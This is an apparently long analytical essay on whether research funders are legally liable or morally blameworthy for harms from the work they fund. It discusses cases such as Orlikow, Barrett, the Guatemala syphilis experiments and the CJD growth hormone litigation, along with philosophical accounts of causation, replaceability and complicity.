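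The CIA claimed the discretionary function exception, but Judge Penn refused to apply it. If the plaintiffs' account was true, the CIA had gone so far beyond its authority that its decision was not an exercise of discretion. The CIA also had a standard to follow, and an official who ignores such a standard is not making policy. In November 1953 a scientist named Frank Olson had fallen or jumped from a hotel window soon after taking a drink that the CIA had secretly laced with LSD. The director, Allen Dulles, then made it clear that such projects needed adequate medical supervision.

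This is hard to reconcile completely with *Barrett*, where the choice of hospital was immune. The facts differ in that the Army chose a respected hospital and broke none of its own rules in doing so, while the CIA had a written application describing the methods and had already seen what could happen when it experimented without proper medical care. But Judge Penn also wrote more broadly that careless selection of contractors or employees is negligence "pure and simple", which Judge Motley did not accept. Penn's position became harder to defend in 1991, when the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Gaubert* that the exception can protect everyday operational choices as well as high-level planning, if they involve policy judgement. Some judges have still relied on him. In 1999, a federal judge in Massachusetts cited *Orlikow* for the point that the government was not immune.

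The patients in *Orlikow* won only a preliminary ruling, although people sometimes say they won the case. The government had asked for summary judgment, meaning a decision in its favour without a trial, and Judge Penn mostly refused. He left it for trial whether Cameron's methods were below the medical standards of the time, whether the CIA should have known this, and whether the treatment had injured the plaintiffs. No court ever decided these questions. The case is still the best authority for the idea that a funder can be negligent merely in choosing what to fund, but it is a single ruling by a trial judge.

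Part of Judge Penn's ruling is no longer good law. The Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, and Cameron's patients were injured in Canada. Judge Penn let their claims continue because the CIA's employees had made their decisions in the United States. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected this reasoning and held that the exclusion covers every injury suffered abroad, wherever the careless decision was made. A person injured today in an experiment at a foreign laboratory could not sue the US agency that paid for it by arguing that officials in Washington had chosen the laboratory carelessly.

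### Finding out who paid

Blauer's family knew within a day that an injection had killed him, but they did not learn until 1975 that the Army had supplied it. The Army had moved the hospital's files on EA 1298 to Maryland, out of reach of a New York subpoena, and had secretly paid half of the $18,000 settlement the family reached with the state in 1955. It was mainly worried that publicity would embarrass it and might prevent it from placing similar contracts in future.

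Someone who sues the US government must normally file a claim within two years of the injury, which would have given the Blauer family until 1955. Judge Motley held that the two years began only when the Army admitted its role, because the family could not have discovered that role earlier with reasonable effort.

Cameron's patients were in a similar position, since the CIA had concealed its funding by using a front organisation. The government argued that they should have learned of the CIA's role from a 1979 book about MKULTRA and from at least 25 articles about Cameron and the CIA. Judge Penn would not assume that the patients had read them. But he dismissed the claim of Mary Morrow, who had learned of the CIA's funding in the summer of 1977 and did not file until March 1981.

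These rulings help a plaintiff whose funder concealed itself, but are less help to someone injured at the end of a long funding chain who never thought to ask where the laboratory's money came from, even though nobody hid it. That person may have known enough to start the limitations period without knowing the funder's name.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and the Guatemala experiments

Between 1946 and 1948, researchers from the US Public Health Service deliberately exposed prisoners, soldiers, sex workers and psychiatric patients in Guatemala to syphilis, gonorrhoea and chancroid. The experiments involved 1,308 people, the youngest of whom was ten. There is no evidence that any of them consented, and some of the psychiatric patients objected.

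Victims and relatives later sued the Rockefeller Foundation, which had not paid for the experiments, along with Johns Hopkins and the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *In re Estate of Alvarez v. Rockefeller Foundation* (2024), a laboratory of the Public Health Service funded the experiments directly. A US government grant also gave the Pan-American Sanitary Bureau, an international health organisation, $110,450 for the work, which makes the bureau an intermediary.

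In February 1947 the foundation assigned one of its associate directors, Frederick Soper, to the bureau, which he went on to lead. Soper was the named investigator for the experiments and kept a journal about them. He remained an officer of the foundation, which paid his salary until the end of 1947. The plaintiffs argued that he was therefore acting for the foundation when he oversaw the research.

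The judges disagreed, because an agent acts on someone's behalf and under that person's control, and paying someone's wages does not by itself prove control. The foundation had paid Soper because the bureau was short of money, and the bureau took over his salary once it could afford to. There was no evidence that he took directions from the foundation. He said he no longer worked for it, and the bureau's constitution forbade its staff to take instructions from outside. The plaintiffs pointed out that Soper shared the foundation's interest in finding a cure for syphilis, but the judges thought this connection far too weak. Funders would have reason to worry if it were enough, since almost every grantee shares its funder's aims.

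At the appeal hearing, the plaintiffs said that Soper had to send the foundation monthly reports. They had not properly raised this before the trial judge, so the appeals judges refused to consider it. The reports might have helped the plaintiffs by showing what the foundation knew, although a funder that receives reports is not necessarily in control. The Army received quarterly reports from Blauer's hospital.

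In a separate opinion, Judge Wilkinson noted that nobody had shown that the foundation was consulted about the experiments or told of their methods. He wrote that the US government had been "the driving force behind these monstrous wrongs". But victims had already sued US officials and the bureau's successor, and lost. The trial judge in that case found that the government had not consented to be sued for the injuries and that the bureau's successor had its own immunity. The plaintiffs therefore could not win damages from the body that had paid for the research and carried it out, which is probably part of why they sued a foundation with such a slight connection to it.

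### A research council that ran its own trial

A British case shows what can happen to a funder that runs research itself. From 1959 the Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes government money for medical research, ran a clinical trial in which children who were not growing properly received human growth hormone taken from the pituitary glands of corpses. The Department of Health took over the programme on 1 July 1977, and it ended in 1985, after nearly 2,000 children had received the hormone. Some of the glands carried Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), which destroys the brain and is always fatal. By November 1998 the disease had killed 27 of the patients.

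In October 1976 Alan Dickinson, a scientist who studied a related disease in sheep, telephoned the MRC to say that the hormone might transmit CJD. A few months later he suggested four ways to make it safer. The BMJ's *Growth hormone deaths blamed on MRC and DoH* (1996) reports that officials never acted on two of the suggestions and only partly acted on a third. They began excluding glands from people who had died with dementia, his fourth suggestion, only in 1980. It also reports that the MRC consulted two virologists in December 1977, one of whom replied that any clinician who used the hormone must be told of "the gruesome possibilities and their imponderable probabilities". The scientists who oversaw its manufacture were told, but the committee of clinicians was not.

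Families of patients who had died, and some patients who were dying, sued the MRC and the Department. They alleged failures in 1973, 1974 and 1977, according to Medical Law Reports' *N v United Kingdom Research Council; The CJD Litigation* (1996). In July 1996 Mr Justice Morland ruled in favour of those who had started treatment after 1 July 1977. He found that if the clinicians had heard the warnings, they would probably have stopped giving the hormone to new patients by then. He thought they could legitimately have continued treating children already on it, so families whose children had started earlier got nothing at first. In 1998 he extended the ruling to patients who had received at least half of their treatment after 1 July 1977.

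Sources disagree on whether the judge found the MRC negligent or only the Department. The BMJ reported that he blamed both, and repeated in *Families win right to compensation over CJD* (1998) that he had found the MRC negligent from July 1977. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1998), the opposition MP Mark Oaten said the same. The health minister, Tessa Jowell, replied that the judge had ruled against the Department "but not the Medical Research Council".

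The minister's version fits the date on which the Department took charge. But the MRC continued to collect and process the glands until 1980, and it was the MRC that Dickinson had warned. The BMJ's first report also appeared within days of the judgment and described the reasoning in some detail, so it may well be right. However, the minister, who spoke for the losing side, had good reason to know which public body had lost.

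On either account, the case was about how two public bodies ran a treatment programme, not whether one of them should have funded it. The MRC was more than a funder here. It had full control, since it could have stopped the trial. The judge could also easily define who might claim, because the programme's records named the patients and he could limit claims by the date of treatment and the method used to prepare the hormone. He could still set such limits in 1998, when he allowed claims from people who had not developed CJD but had become mentally ill from fear of it. The judges in the EcoHealth cases could find no comparable limit.

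### Giving to a group known to be violent

A plaintiff who accuses a funder of knowingly helping with a wrong need not prove that the funder controlled anybody, but there must have been a wrong to help with. If a careful laboratory has an accident, there was no wrong at the time of the grant that the funder could have knowingly assisted. The law better fits cases like Guatemala, where the experiment itself was the wrong.

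The plaintiffs in *Alvarez* also tried this, under the Alien Tort Statute, which allows foreigners to sue in American courts over certain violations of international law. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit interprets the statute to mean that a defendant aids and abets a violation only if it gives substantial help with the purpose of bringing the violation about. Knowing that it is helping is not enough. The judges did not have to apply this test, because they had already found that Soper was not acting for the foundation. The Supreme Court has since taken up the more basic question of whether the statute permits such claims at all, in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* (2026), a case about Cisco's work for the Chinese authorities. The purpose test described here is therefore the Fourth Circuit's position as of 2024.

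American courts have ruled most strongly against donors in a case about terrorism. In 1996 Hamas gunmen killed David Boim, a 17-year-old American, at a bus stop in the West Bank. His parents accused several American organisations and one man of funding Hamas, and sued them under a federal statute that lets victims of international terrorism claim three times their losses.

The parents could not show that any defendant's money had bought the gun or paid the gunmen. In *Boim v. Holy Land Foundation* (2008), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that they didn't need to. Judge Richard Posner compared the donors to people who separately light fires that join and burn down a house. Each person is liable, even if the other fire would have been enough to destroy it. Posner also reasoned that a gift for a Hamas clinic leaves Hamas with more to spend on weapons, and that the clinic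 makes Hamas more popular. A donor that knew Hamas carried out terrorist attacks, or was deliberately indifferent to whether it did, was therefore liable even if the gift was for charitable work.

Judge Posner applied the same rule to funding chains. A donor whose money reaches Hamas through two intermediaries is liable if the donor knows where it ends up or is reckless in failing to find out. No other case in this section extends liability so far up a funding chain. The court upheld the judgment against two of the organisations but sent the claim against the Holy Land Foundation back to the trial court.

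Applying this to research funders requires a good deal of caution. Congress had made it a crime to give material support for terrorism, and the judges were interpreting a statute meant to cut off the money. A laboratory that takes risks with viruses does not aim to kill people, and its funder commits no crime by paying for lawful research. The comparison with fires also raises a difficult causation problem when several funders support one project, but a court would first need a reason to treat the funding as wrongful.

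### What counts as taking part

In 2016 Congress added liability for aiding and abetting to the terrorism statute, and the Supreme Court interpreted this change in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of Nawras Alassaf, who died in an Islamic State (ISIS) attack on an Istanbul nightclub, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They said the companies had known for years that ISIS used their sites to recruit and raise money, and had done too little about it.

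The justices unanimously held that this was not enough. They relied on *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman had kept the accounts for her partner's burglary business for years. She was not there when he killed a man during a burglary, and said she knew nothing about his crimes, but the court held her liable for the death. The justices read the case to mean that an aider and abettor must consciously and culpably take part in another person's wrong. The more substantial the help, the less evidence of guilty knowledge a court may need to hold the defendant liable. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user and were largely indifferent to it.

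The plaintiffs also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS through its system for paying people who post videos. The justices rejected this claim too, partly because the complaint did not say how much Google had paid, so the sum might have been just $50.

*Taamneh* protects a research funder less than it protects a social media company, because a funder selects its grantees, while the company lets almost anyone open an account. If a proposal describes experiments on people who have not consented, a funder that approves it can hardly claim to have been passive. Cameron's patients might have made this complaint against the CIA under the modern test. But if the proposal describes a lawful experiment with a small chance of disaster, it is difficult to say what wrong the funder has consciously joined, even if it knew the risk and should have refused.

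### The verdict against Greenpeace Fund

A North Dakota jury's verdict in March 2025 will worry grantmaking charities more than any of these decisions. Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, had sued three Greenpeace organisations over the 2016 and 2017 protests against its Dakota Access Pipeline. One of them, Greenpeace Fund, raises money and makes grants, including to Greenpeace USA, which runs campaigns. The Fund denied taking any part in the protests.

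The jury found all three organisations liable, though not all on the same claims, and awarded about $667 million. The Fund's share was about $131 million. In October 2025 the trial judge cut the total to about $345 million.

Juries don't give reasons, so we can't know whether this one held the Fund liable for its grants or because it thought the Fund had joined in the campaign. The verdict also sets no precedent. The Fund had a much closer relationship with its grantee than most foundations do, including a shared name, and the alleged wrongs included defamation and interference with a business, which people commit on purpose. Still, the case shows that being a legally separate grantmaker doesn't guarantee a funder the dismissal before trial that EcoHealth received.

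### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the suits against EcoHealth. The third column gives the court's findings or, if there were none, the plaintiffs' allegations.

| Case | The payer's role | What it knew | Its control over the harmful work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Barrett* (1987) | The Army paid a hospital, made the chemicals and tested them on mice | That the hospital would inject patients without more animal tests | None day to day over the hospital, but complete over the mouse tests | Liable for $702,044, because of the mouse tests |
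| *Orlikow* (1988) | The CIA paid a psychiatrist through a front organisation | His methods, from his application; whether it should have known they were improper was disputed | None claimed | Most claims allowed to go to trial; no verdict |
| Growth hormone litigation (1996) | The MRC and then the Department of Health ran the programme | A scientist's warning from October 1976 | Complete for whichever body was running it | Department negligent; accounts conflict on the MRC |
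| *Boim* (2008) | Organisations gave money that supported Hamas | That Hamas was violent, or they were deliberately indifferent | None needed | Judgment upheld against two organisations |
| *Taamneh* (2023) | Companies hosted ISIS accounts; Google allegedly shared revenue | That ISIS used their sites | None over the attack | Companies won |
| *Alvarez* (2024) | A foundation paid an official's salary, but not for the experiments | Nothing shown about the methods | None | Foundation won |
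| Greenpeace Fund (2025) | A charity made grants to an affiliated campaign group | Disputed | Disputed | Jury award of about $131 million, before the judge cut the total |

In the two research cases that ended in liability, the defendant had itself carelessly done dangerous work. Knowledge mattered in the growth hormone case because the people who received the warning were also running the programme and could have acted on it. Knowledge without control was enough for liability only in *Boim*, where a statute applied to the funding itself. The Greenpeace verdict may be another exception, but no one can be sure.

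None of these decisions improves the injured outsiders' chances against the foundation that gave $2 million and only read the annual reports. If its own scientists had prepared the pathogen, or its staff had sat on the project's safety committee and withheld a warning from the researchers, the outsiders could rely on *Barrett* or the growth hormone litigation. They would still have to persuade a court that the duty extended beyond the patients and laboratory workers. The hardest case is a foundation that read an alarming proposal, understood it and funded it anyway. The outsiders' best authority would be *Orlikow*, but a New York judge would probably hold that *Golden* had already decided the question against them.

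## Does paying for research make the funder a cause of its harm?

A foundation that isn't legally liable for harm caused by research it funded might still deserve blame. Its defenders could say that it only paid for the work, meaning either that the researchers made their own decisions or that somebody else would have supplied the money. Philosophers have debated both excuses for decades, mostly using examples about murderers, burglars and rescuers.

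### When the researchers make their own decisions

*Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is the classic account of how a later choice can cut off responsibility. Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992) explains that they thought courts decide causal questions using everyday distinctions. An event would not happen without countless conditions, but people call only a few of them causes. Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law*, a guide for students, gives the example of a fire, which needs a dropped match, oxygen and something to burn. People call the match the cause because the oxygen and the fuel are normal. A later person's act can also break the chain between an earlier event and the harm if it is "free, voluntary and informed".

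A laboratory accident doesn't meet that condition. Although the researchers freely chose to run the experiment, a technician who tears a glove has not chosen to release a virus, so on this account the causal chain from the grant to the harm is intact. *Barrett* fits this account, since the hospital's mistakes did not excuse the Army. A researcher who knowingly switched off an alarm would be a harder case, because he would have chosen the danger though not the harm.

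The account gives funders their strongest defence when someone deliberately misuses the research. If a laboratory publishes a way to make a virus more transmissible and a terrorist uses it, the terrorist's decision is free and informed. But Hart and Honoré accepted that a person can be responsible for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm, especially by neglecting a precaution meant to prevent it. A decorator who leaves a client's house unlocked while he goes out for wallpaper is responsible for what a thief takes. A foundation that insisted on full publication of the method might be responsible in the same way.

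The account does not protect a funder whose grantee does exactly what the funder paid for. Ewen Cameron chose his methods freely, but the CIA had approved them. Hart and Honoré treated giving someone a reason to act, such as an order or a payment, as a separate way of becoming responsible for what that person does. Otherwise, anyone who hired a killer could use the killer's free choice as a defense. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that accomplices often cause nothing, but even he accepts in *Causeless complicity* (2007) that someone who hires a hit man who has no other interest in the victim has caused the killing.

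Whether something counts as a cause or a background condition depends on the setting. Oxygen is usually a background condition of a fire, but Hart and Honoré pointed out that if a laboratory takes special care to keep oxygen out and a fire starts, people will call the oxygen the cause. A funder might also argue that its money is a background condition, since every laboratory needs money. But if most funders refuse to pay for a certain kind of experiment because of its dangers, people are more likely to see a foundation that pays for one as a cause of the harm.

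The legal scholar Andrew Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues that psychology experiments support Hart and Honoré's two main principles, abnormality and choice. The principles therefore describe well how people select causes, but the contributors whom people overlook may still be to blame.

### If somebody else would have paid

A funder is replaceable if someone else would have funded the project. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) defines an agent's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with the agent minus its value without the agent. For a harmful grant, this is the harm that would not have happened if the funder had refused.

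Take the foundation that gives $2 million to a $5 million project with an expected harm of $1 million. Assume that one other funder supplies the remaining $3 million and that the project needs its full budget to run. If responsibility follows the budget, the foundation's part is

$1 million × 0.40 = $400,000.

Now suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that a new funder would have replaced the $2 million. If the foundation refuses, the expected harm falls to $750,000, so its counterfactual contribution is

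$1 million − (0.75 × $1 million) = $250,000.

The $250,000 is the better guide to what the foundation should do, because it is the part of the expected harm that depends on the foundation's decision. But the figure is correct only if the replacement funder would run the project in the same way. If the new funder would insist on safety measures that halved the risk, the foundation's grant adds $625,000 of expected harm. If the new funder would be careless enough to double the risk, refusing would raise the expected harm to $1.5 million, and the foundation would protect outsiders by paying. A funder that likes a project can easily persuade itself that its rivals are eager to fund it and would be careless, and once it has made the grant, nobody can check whether it was right.

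Another problem with the excuse is that it applies to the risk but not to the disaster, because accidents depend on small details. If another funder had provided the money three months later, the project would still have carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a leak, but it almost certainly would not have had this leak on this day. So after the disaster, the foundation can't truthfully say that the leak would have happened anyway.

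However, the cleaner who swapped shifts that week can't say the harm would have happened anyway either, and nobody would blame the cleaner. The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses a similar case in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). Hitler's parents acted wrongly in having a child only in the sense that it would have been wrong if they had known the consequences. They deserve no blame, because they couldn't have known. A funder's blame depends on the harm it had reason to expect when it paid, and the chance that another funder would have replaced it is relevant again to that expectation.

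### Contributions that add up to more than the harm

If nobody would have replaced the other funder's $3 million, the project would not have happened without that money, so that funder's counterfactual contribution is the full $1 million of expected harm. Adding the foundation's $250,000 gives $1.25 million, which is more than the project's total expected harm. If both funders are irreplaceable, the total is $2 million.

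Several people can each be responsible for the whole of the same outcome. A blog post about charity, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, gives the example of someone who wins a debate by the votes of two judges out of three. She would have lost if either of those judges had voted against her, or if she had not made the effort herself, so all three people are each responsible for the whole victory. Each person's responsibility is measured by what their own choice changed, so the total need not be 100%.

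Shares of responsibility must add up to 100% when they are used to divide compensation. If the harm comes to $10 billion, the outsiders who were harmed should not collect $12.5 billion. But Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to use these shares to make decisions.

In his first example, four people are ready to save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift, and four are enough. A fifth could join them or save ten other people on his own. If all five would count as saving an equal share of the miners, his share would be twenty, so he should join, and the ten others die even though the miners didn't need him. In a second version, there are only four rescuers and all are needed, but one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. By the same reasoning, his share of the hundred is only twenty-five, so he should leave, and fifty more people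 die than if he had stayed.

A funder can make the same mistake. Suppose that no one else would replace the foundation's $2 million, and that its one safety officer has time either to arrange its withdrawal from the project or to fix an unrelated danger with an expected harm of $600,000. If the foundation counts only its 40 per cent share of the project's $1 million expected harm, or $400,000, it will tell her to fix the other danger. It will then prevent $600,000 of expected harm when it could have prevented $1 million by withdrawing.

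### Two funders who could each have paid for everything

A different difficulty arises when a project has more willing funders than it needs. Suppose two foundations each pay half of the $5 million, and either would have paid the full amount if the other had refused. Neither foundation's decision changes whether the project is funded, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero to the project's $1 million of expected harm.

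Sempere recommends the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group produces. One imagines the funders joining the project one at a time, in every possible order, works out what each adds at the moment it joins, and takes the average. If foundation A joins first, its money is enough, so it adds the whole $1 million and B adds nothing. If B joins first, the figures are reversed. Each foundation's share is therefore

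(½ × $1 million) + (½ × $0) = $500,000.

Shapley shares always add up to the total, and funders in identical positions get identical shares. Sempere applies the method to an imagined case in which ten people each release a replica of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and the first release does all the damage. Each person's counterfactual contribution is zero, but each person's Shapley share is a tenth.

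A half each seems fair if we count only the funders. But the project also needs the researchers, and if we count them as a third party, there are six possible orders. The researchers complete the project in four of them and each foundation completes it in one, so each foundation's share falls from a half to a sixth.

The method can assign a share to someone who did nothing. In Sempere's example, a job produces 100 units of good and has three qualified applicants. The employer gets credit for 75 units and each applicant gets credit for 8.33, including the two the employer rejects. By the same logic, a standby funder that never paid would share responsibility for the leak.

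Sempere would like donors to use Shapley values to make decisions as well. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project needs both their gifts and does 15 units of good, while two smaller projects need $1,000 each and do 10 units apiece. If both donors want the largest counterfactual impact, each may join the shared project and claim all 15 units, though they would have achieved 20 by each funding a smaller one. This is a good reason for donors to talk before they give. But if Bob has already given his $1,000 to the shared project, Alice adds 15 units by joining him and only 10 by going elsewhere. If she counted only her Shapley share of 7.5, she would go elsewhere, which is the mistake Parfit's rescuers made. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing compensation after a disaster than for deciding whether to fund something.

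### What people do together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit rejected equal shares but held that a replaceable contributor can act wrongly. He imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither makes the victim worse off, given what the other does. Parfit argued that an act can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. This seems to be the right explanation for the two foundations as well.

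The difficulty is deciding who belongs to the group. The victim would also have lived if both killers and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, so Parfit had to explain why this doesn't implicate Astaire. He proposed that the people who together do the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. This gives an awkward result for funders, because the researchers alone could have prevented the leak by declining to do the experiment. They are therefore the smallest group, which excludes both foundations. Under Parfit's principle, the foundations acted wrongly only if one first sets the researchers aside.

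According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Jackson objected that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, need only consider the effects of the single act. Eggleston defended Parfit's position but thought it committed Parfit to saying that merely taking part can matter morally, which is hard to reconcile with his rejection of shares.

By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind, writing that "the mistake was mine" and that there was never any need to appeal to what people do together. He now explained the shooting by what each killer had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, each expected his own shot to kill, which is enough to make shooting wrong. If they had agreed to shoot together, each had by agreeing made the other more likely to shoot.

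Foundations that fund a project jointly often resemble the killers who agreed to act together. One foundation promises half the money on condition that the other promises the rest. By the time they send it, either foundation may be replaceable, but each promise helped to secure the other. A foundation can't use a commitment it helped to secure as an excuse.

Parfit's later view makes it harder to condemn two foundations that never spoke to each other, if each was certain that the other would pay. He thought that each person should still hold back if they lose nothing by it and there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. But a foundation that refuses may well lose something, such as its say over safety. If each foundation really was certain to be replaced, Parfit could judge only their motives. He suggested that people who take part in order to shield one another from responsibility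 may deserve blame.

Neither version of Parfit's view excuses a gift because it is small. In one of his best-known cases, a thousand torturers each press a button that adds an imperceptible amount of pain to each of a thousand victims. Each torturer acts as wrongly as if he had inflicted all of one victim's pain. Suppose a thousand donors give $5,000 each to the $5 million project, and the amount of dangerous work grows in proportion to the budget. Each gift then adds $1,000 of expected harm, or 20 cents per dollar, the same rate as if one donor had paid for everything.

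### Taking part in someone else's wrong

Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that responsibility for what groups do does not depend on making a difference. His argument starts from two assumptions that, according to Levine in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, most of us learn as children: people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could control whether it occurred. Members of a large group often meet neither condition. Kutz therefore proposes that someone who intentionally participates in a wrong that others do, or a harm they cause, is accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make". In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer explains participation with Kutz's example of a picnic. One person buys the wine and another the cheese, each as part of something they mean to do together, and afterwards either can say "we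 did it".

On this view, a foundation that chooses to fund an unethical experiment because it wants the results is accountable for it, even if ten other funders were waiting to pay. In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz extends the argument to help that nobody uses. He discusses Larkin, a New Zealand man who overheard people planning to rob a liquor store and went to keep watch outside without telling them. Larkin said he arrived after the burglary was over. Kutz thinks that if Larkin had come in time, he would have been an accomplice, even though he gave no warning and the burglars did not know he was there. Kutz also gives the example of someone who provides money in case a crime costs more than the criminal can afford. By this reasoning, a funder that promises to cover any overspending on an unethical experiment is complicit even if the laboratory stays within its budget.

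Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that accomplices do make a difference. One of his reasons, as Kutz reports it, is that a crime committed with someone's help is a different crime from one committed without it. Kutz replies that giving a murderer a red shirt to replace his green one also changes the description of the crime, but has no causal bearing on the killing. A funder could make the same reply if its grant changed only the name on the cheque. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* defends the causal requirement differently. It argues that a person can be causally involved in a harm that would have happened without him, so examples like the two killers don't show that causation is irrelevant.

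An Alabama case from the 1890s suggests a position between them. Judge Tally's brothers-in-law set out to kill a man named Ross, and someone telegraphed a warning. Tally wired the telegraph operator not to deliver it. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved Ross, but the court held that it was enough that Tally had deprived him of "a single chance of life". If there was a 75 per cent chance that another funder would have paid for the project, the foundation's grant likewise deprived the outsiders of a 25 per cent chance that it would never run. Kutz would call Tally complicit, but he denies that removing a chance is the same as causing a death.

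Kutz's principle is hard to apply to accidents. A foundation that funds a virus experiment intends to take part in research, and nobody in the project intends the virus to escape. If it does escape, it is hard to say what the foundation is complicit in, unless running the risk was itself a wrong to people outside the project. The law of aiding and abetting has the same problem with accidents.

Funders may also make their aims sound more innocent than they are. Kutz considers Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory where the Defense Department pays for research with likely uses in weapons. He thinks she can't limit her responsibility by saying she only works in the lab, because her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Likewise, a foundation that chose a proposal to make a virus more transmissible can't limit its responsibility by saying it only supports basic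 science.

Pauer-Studer points out that some people easily sustain denials like Miriam's, which Kutz treats as psychologically unsustainable. She would instead ask whether the denial is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution a person works for. This test suits foundations because they publish their aims and selection criteria, which anyone can compare with their grants. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend Kutz's principle from intentional participation to knowing participation. A foundation could then be complicit in a wrong it did not want but knew it was helping with.

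### Degrees of complicity

Kutz's principle is more useful for deciding whether someone is complicit than for deciding how seriously. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin grade complicity by how bad the main wrong was, how freely and knowingly the accomplice acted, how much the help contributed, and how far the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A shared purpose makes complicity worse but isn't necessary for it. To judge the contribution, they ask, among other things, how essential it was, how close it was to the wrong, whether the accomplice could reverse it, and whether the accomplice helped plan the wrong.

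The CIA's grant to Cameron does badly on nearly all of these criteria. The CIA sought him out, knew his methods and wanted the results. The Rockefeller Foundation paid Frederick Soper's salary while he oversaw terrible experiments in Guatemala. Without evidence that the Foundation knew the experiments' methods or shared their purpose, its complicity would be slight at most.

Replaceability makes a contribution less essential, so it can reduce a funder's blame without removing it. This seems closer to most people's view than either Kutz's view that replaceability doesn't matter or the view that it is a complete excuse. The drawback is that the factors have no common scale, so two people could agree on every fact about a grant and still disagree on whether the funder's knowledge outweighs its small contribution.

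### Enabling harm and doing harm

Moral philosophers usually hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Paying for a dangerous experiment doesn't clearly count as either. If a virus escapes from a lab, a foundation that funded the work did not release it, but it did more than fail to prevent the release.

In *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland distinguish enabling harm from doing harm and allowing it. Someone who pushes a cart at a pedestrian does harm. Someone who sees a runaway cart coming and fails to put a rock in its way allows harm. Someone who takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart enables harm, because he removes an obstacle to a process that someone or something else started. Barry and Øverland place responsibility for enabling harm roughly between responsibility for doing it and for allowing it. In a 2014 study with Matthew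 Lindauer, they found that ordinary people also distinguish the three when deciding who should pay compensation, though this doesn't prove that people are right to do so.

An unrestricted gift to a laboratory looks like enabling, because it removes a financial obstacle to an experiment the researchers already wanted to do. A foundation that designs the experiment and looks for someone to carry it out does more than enable it, because the foundation has started the process itself. A foundation that turns down a laboratory's request for better air filters has at most allowed any leak that results. Most project grants fall between the unrestricted gift and the commissioned experiment, because the researchers propose the work but often write the proposal to suit what the funder has said it wants.

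If enabling harm is less serious than doing it, a foundation may need to give up less to avoid enabling harm than to avoid doing it. But it still needs a better justification for enabling harm than someone would need for merely failing to help, and the fact that it didn't do the experiment itself is not enough.

### Which grants the views condemn

The table applies three of these approaches to four kinds of grant.

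| Grant | The difference it makes | Hart and Honoré on free acts | Kutz on participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experiment on people who have not consented, when another funder would certainly have paid | Little objection to its effects | Condemned, because the grantee does what the funder paid for | Condemned |
| A careful virus experiment that nobody else would fund | Condemned if the full $1 million of expected harm outweighs the benefits | An accidental leak does not break the chain, but the money may count as background | Condemned only if the risk is itself a wrong |
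| Research whose published method a terrorist uses | Depends on how likely misuse was | Not condemned, unless the funder should have guarded against misuse | Not condemned, because the funder has no common project with the terrorist |
| General support for a laboratory that does dangerous work with other income | Depends on what the laboratory does with the money the gift frees | Usually background | Not condemned, though Lawson might disagree if the work is wrongful and the funder knows about it |

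The views differ most on the experiment conducted without consent. A funder who considers only what difference its money made can say that refusing would have spared nobody. Parfit would answer that funders can rarely be certain of this, and that agreeing to pay may encourage others to pay. Both answers are fair, but they make whether the funder did wrong depend on facts about other funders. Kutz is more convincing here, because the obvious objection is that this funder knowingly paid for people's abuse.

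His approach is much less useful for accidents, where the judgment has to rest mostly on expected harm. The foundation in the running example paid for lawful research that nobody meant to end in disaster. Its grant added $250,000 of expected harm, or up to $1 million if the 75 per cent figure was wishful thinking, and that counts against it. The foundation would be to blame if the research was plainly not worth that risk to outsiders, or if the foundation never tried to find out whether it was.

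## What should a funder foresee, and how much checking is enough?

It is unfair to blame a funder for a harm it could not have foreseen. But people who call a laboratory leak foreseeable can mean that the funder should have predicted this particular accident, that it should have predicted an accident of this kind, or only that everybody knew the field was dangerous. Which of these they mean matters a good deal for blame, though in New York none of them would be enough to create a legal duty of care.

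### How precise the foresight has to be

Suppose a technician tears a glove, doesn't notice, and carries a virus home to her family. Nobody at the foundation that funded the work could have predicted the torn glove. If blame required predicting that kind of detail, no funder would ever be to blame for an accident.

Knowing that virology is dangerous isn't enough to make a funder responsible for harm. Everyone who funds virology knows this, including those who fund vaccines, and they could act on it only by ceasing to fund the field. A standard based on this knowledge would condemn all of them, so it couldn't identify the careless ones.

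The more sensible standard is whether the funder could foresee the kind of harm, which here is an infected worker carrying a virus out of the building. Precautions usually guard against a kind of harm rather than a particular accident. A laboratory that monitors exposed workers and keeps them at home when they fall ill protects the neighbours whether the worker tore a glove or dropped a flask. The foundation could have asked for such a rule without imagining either accident.

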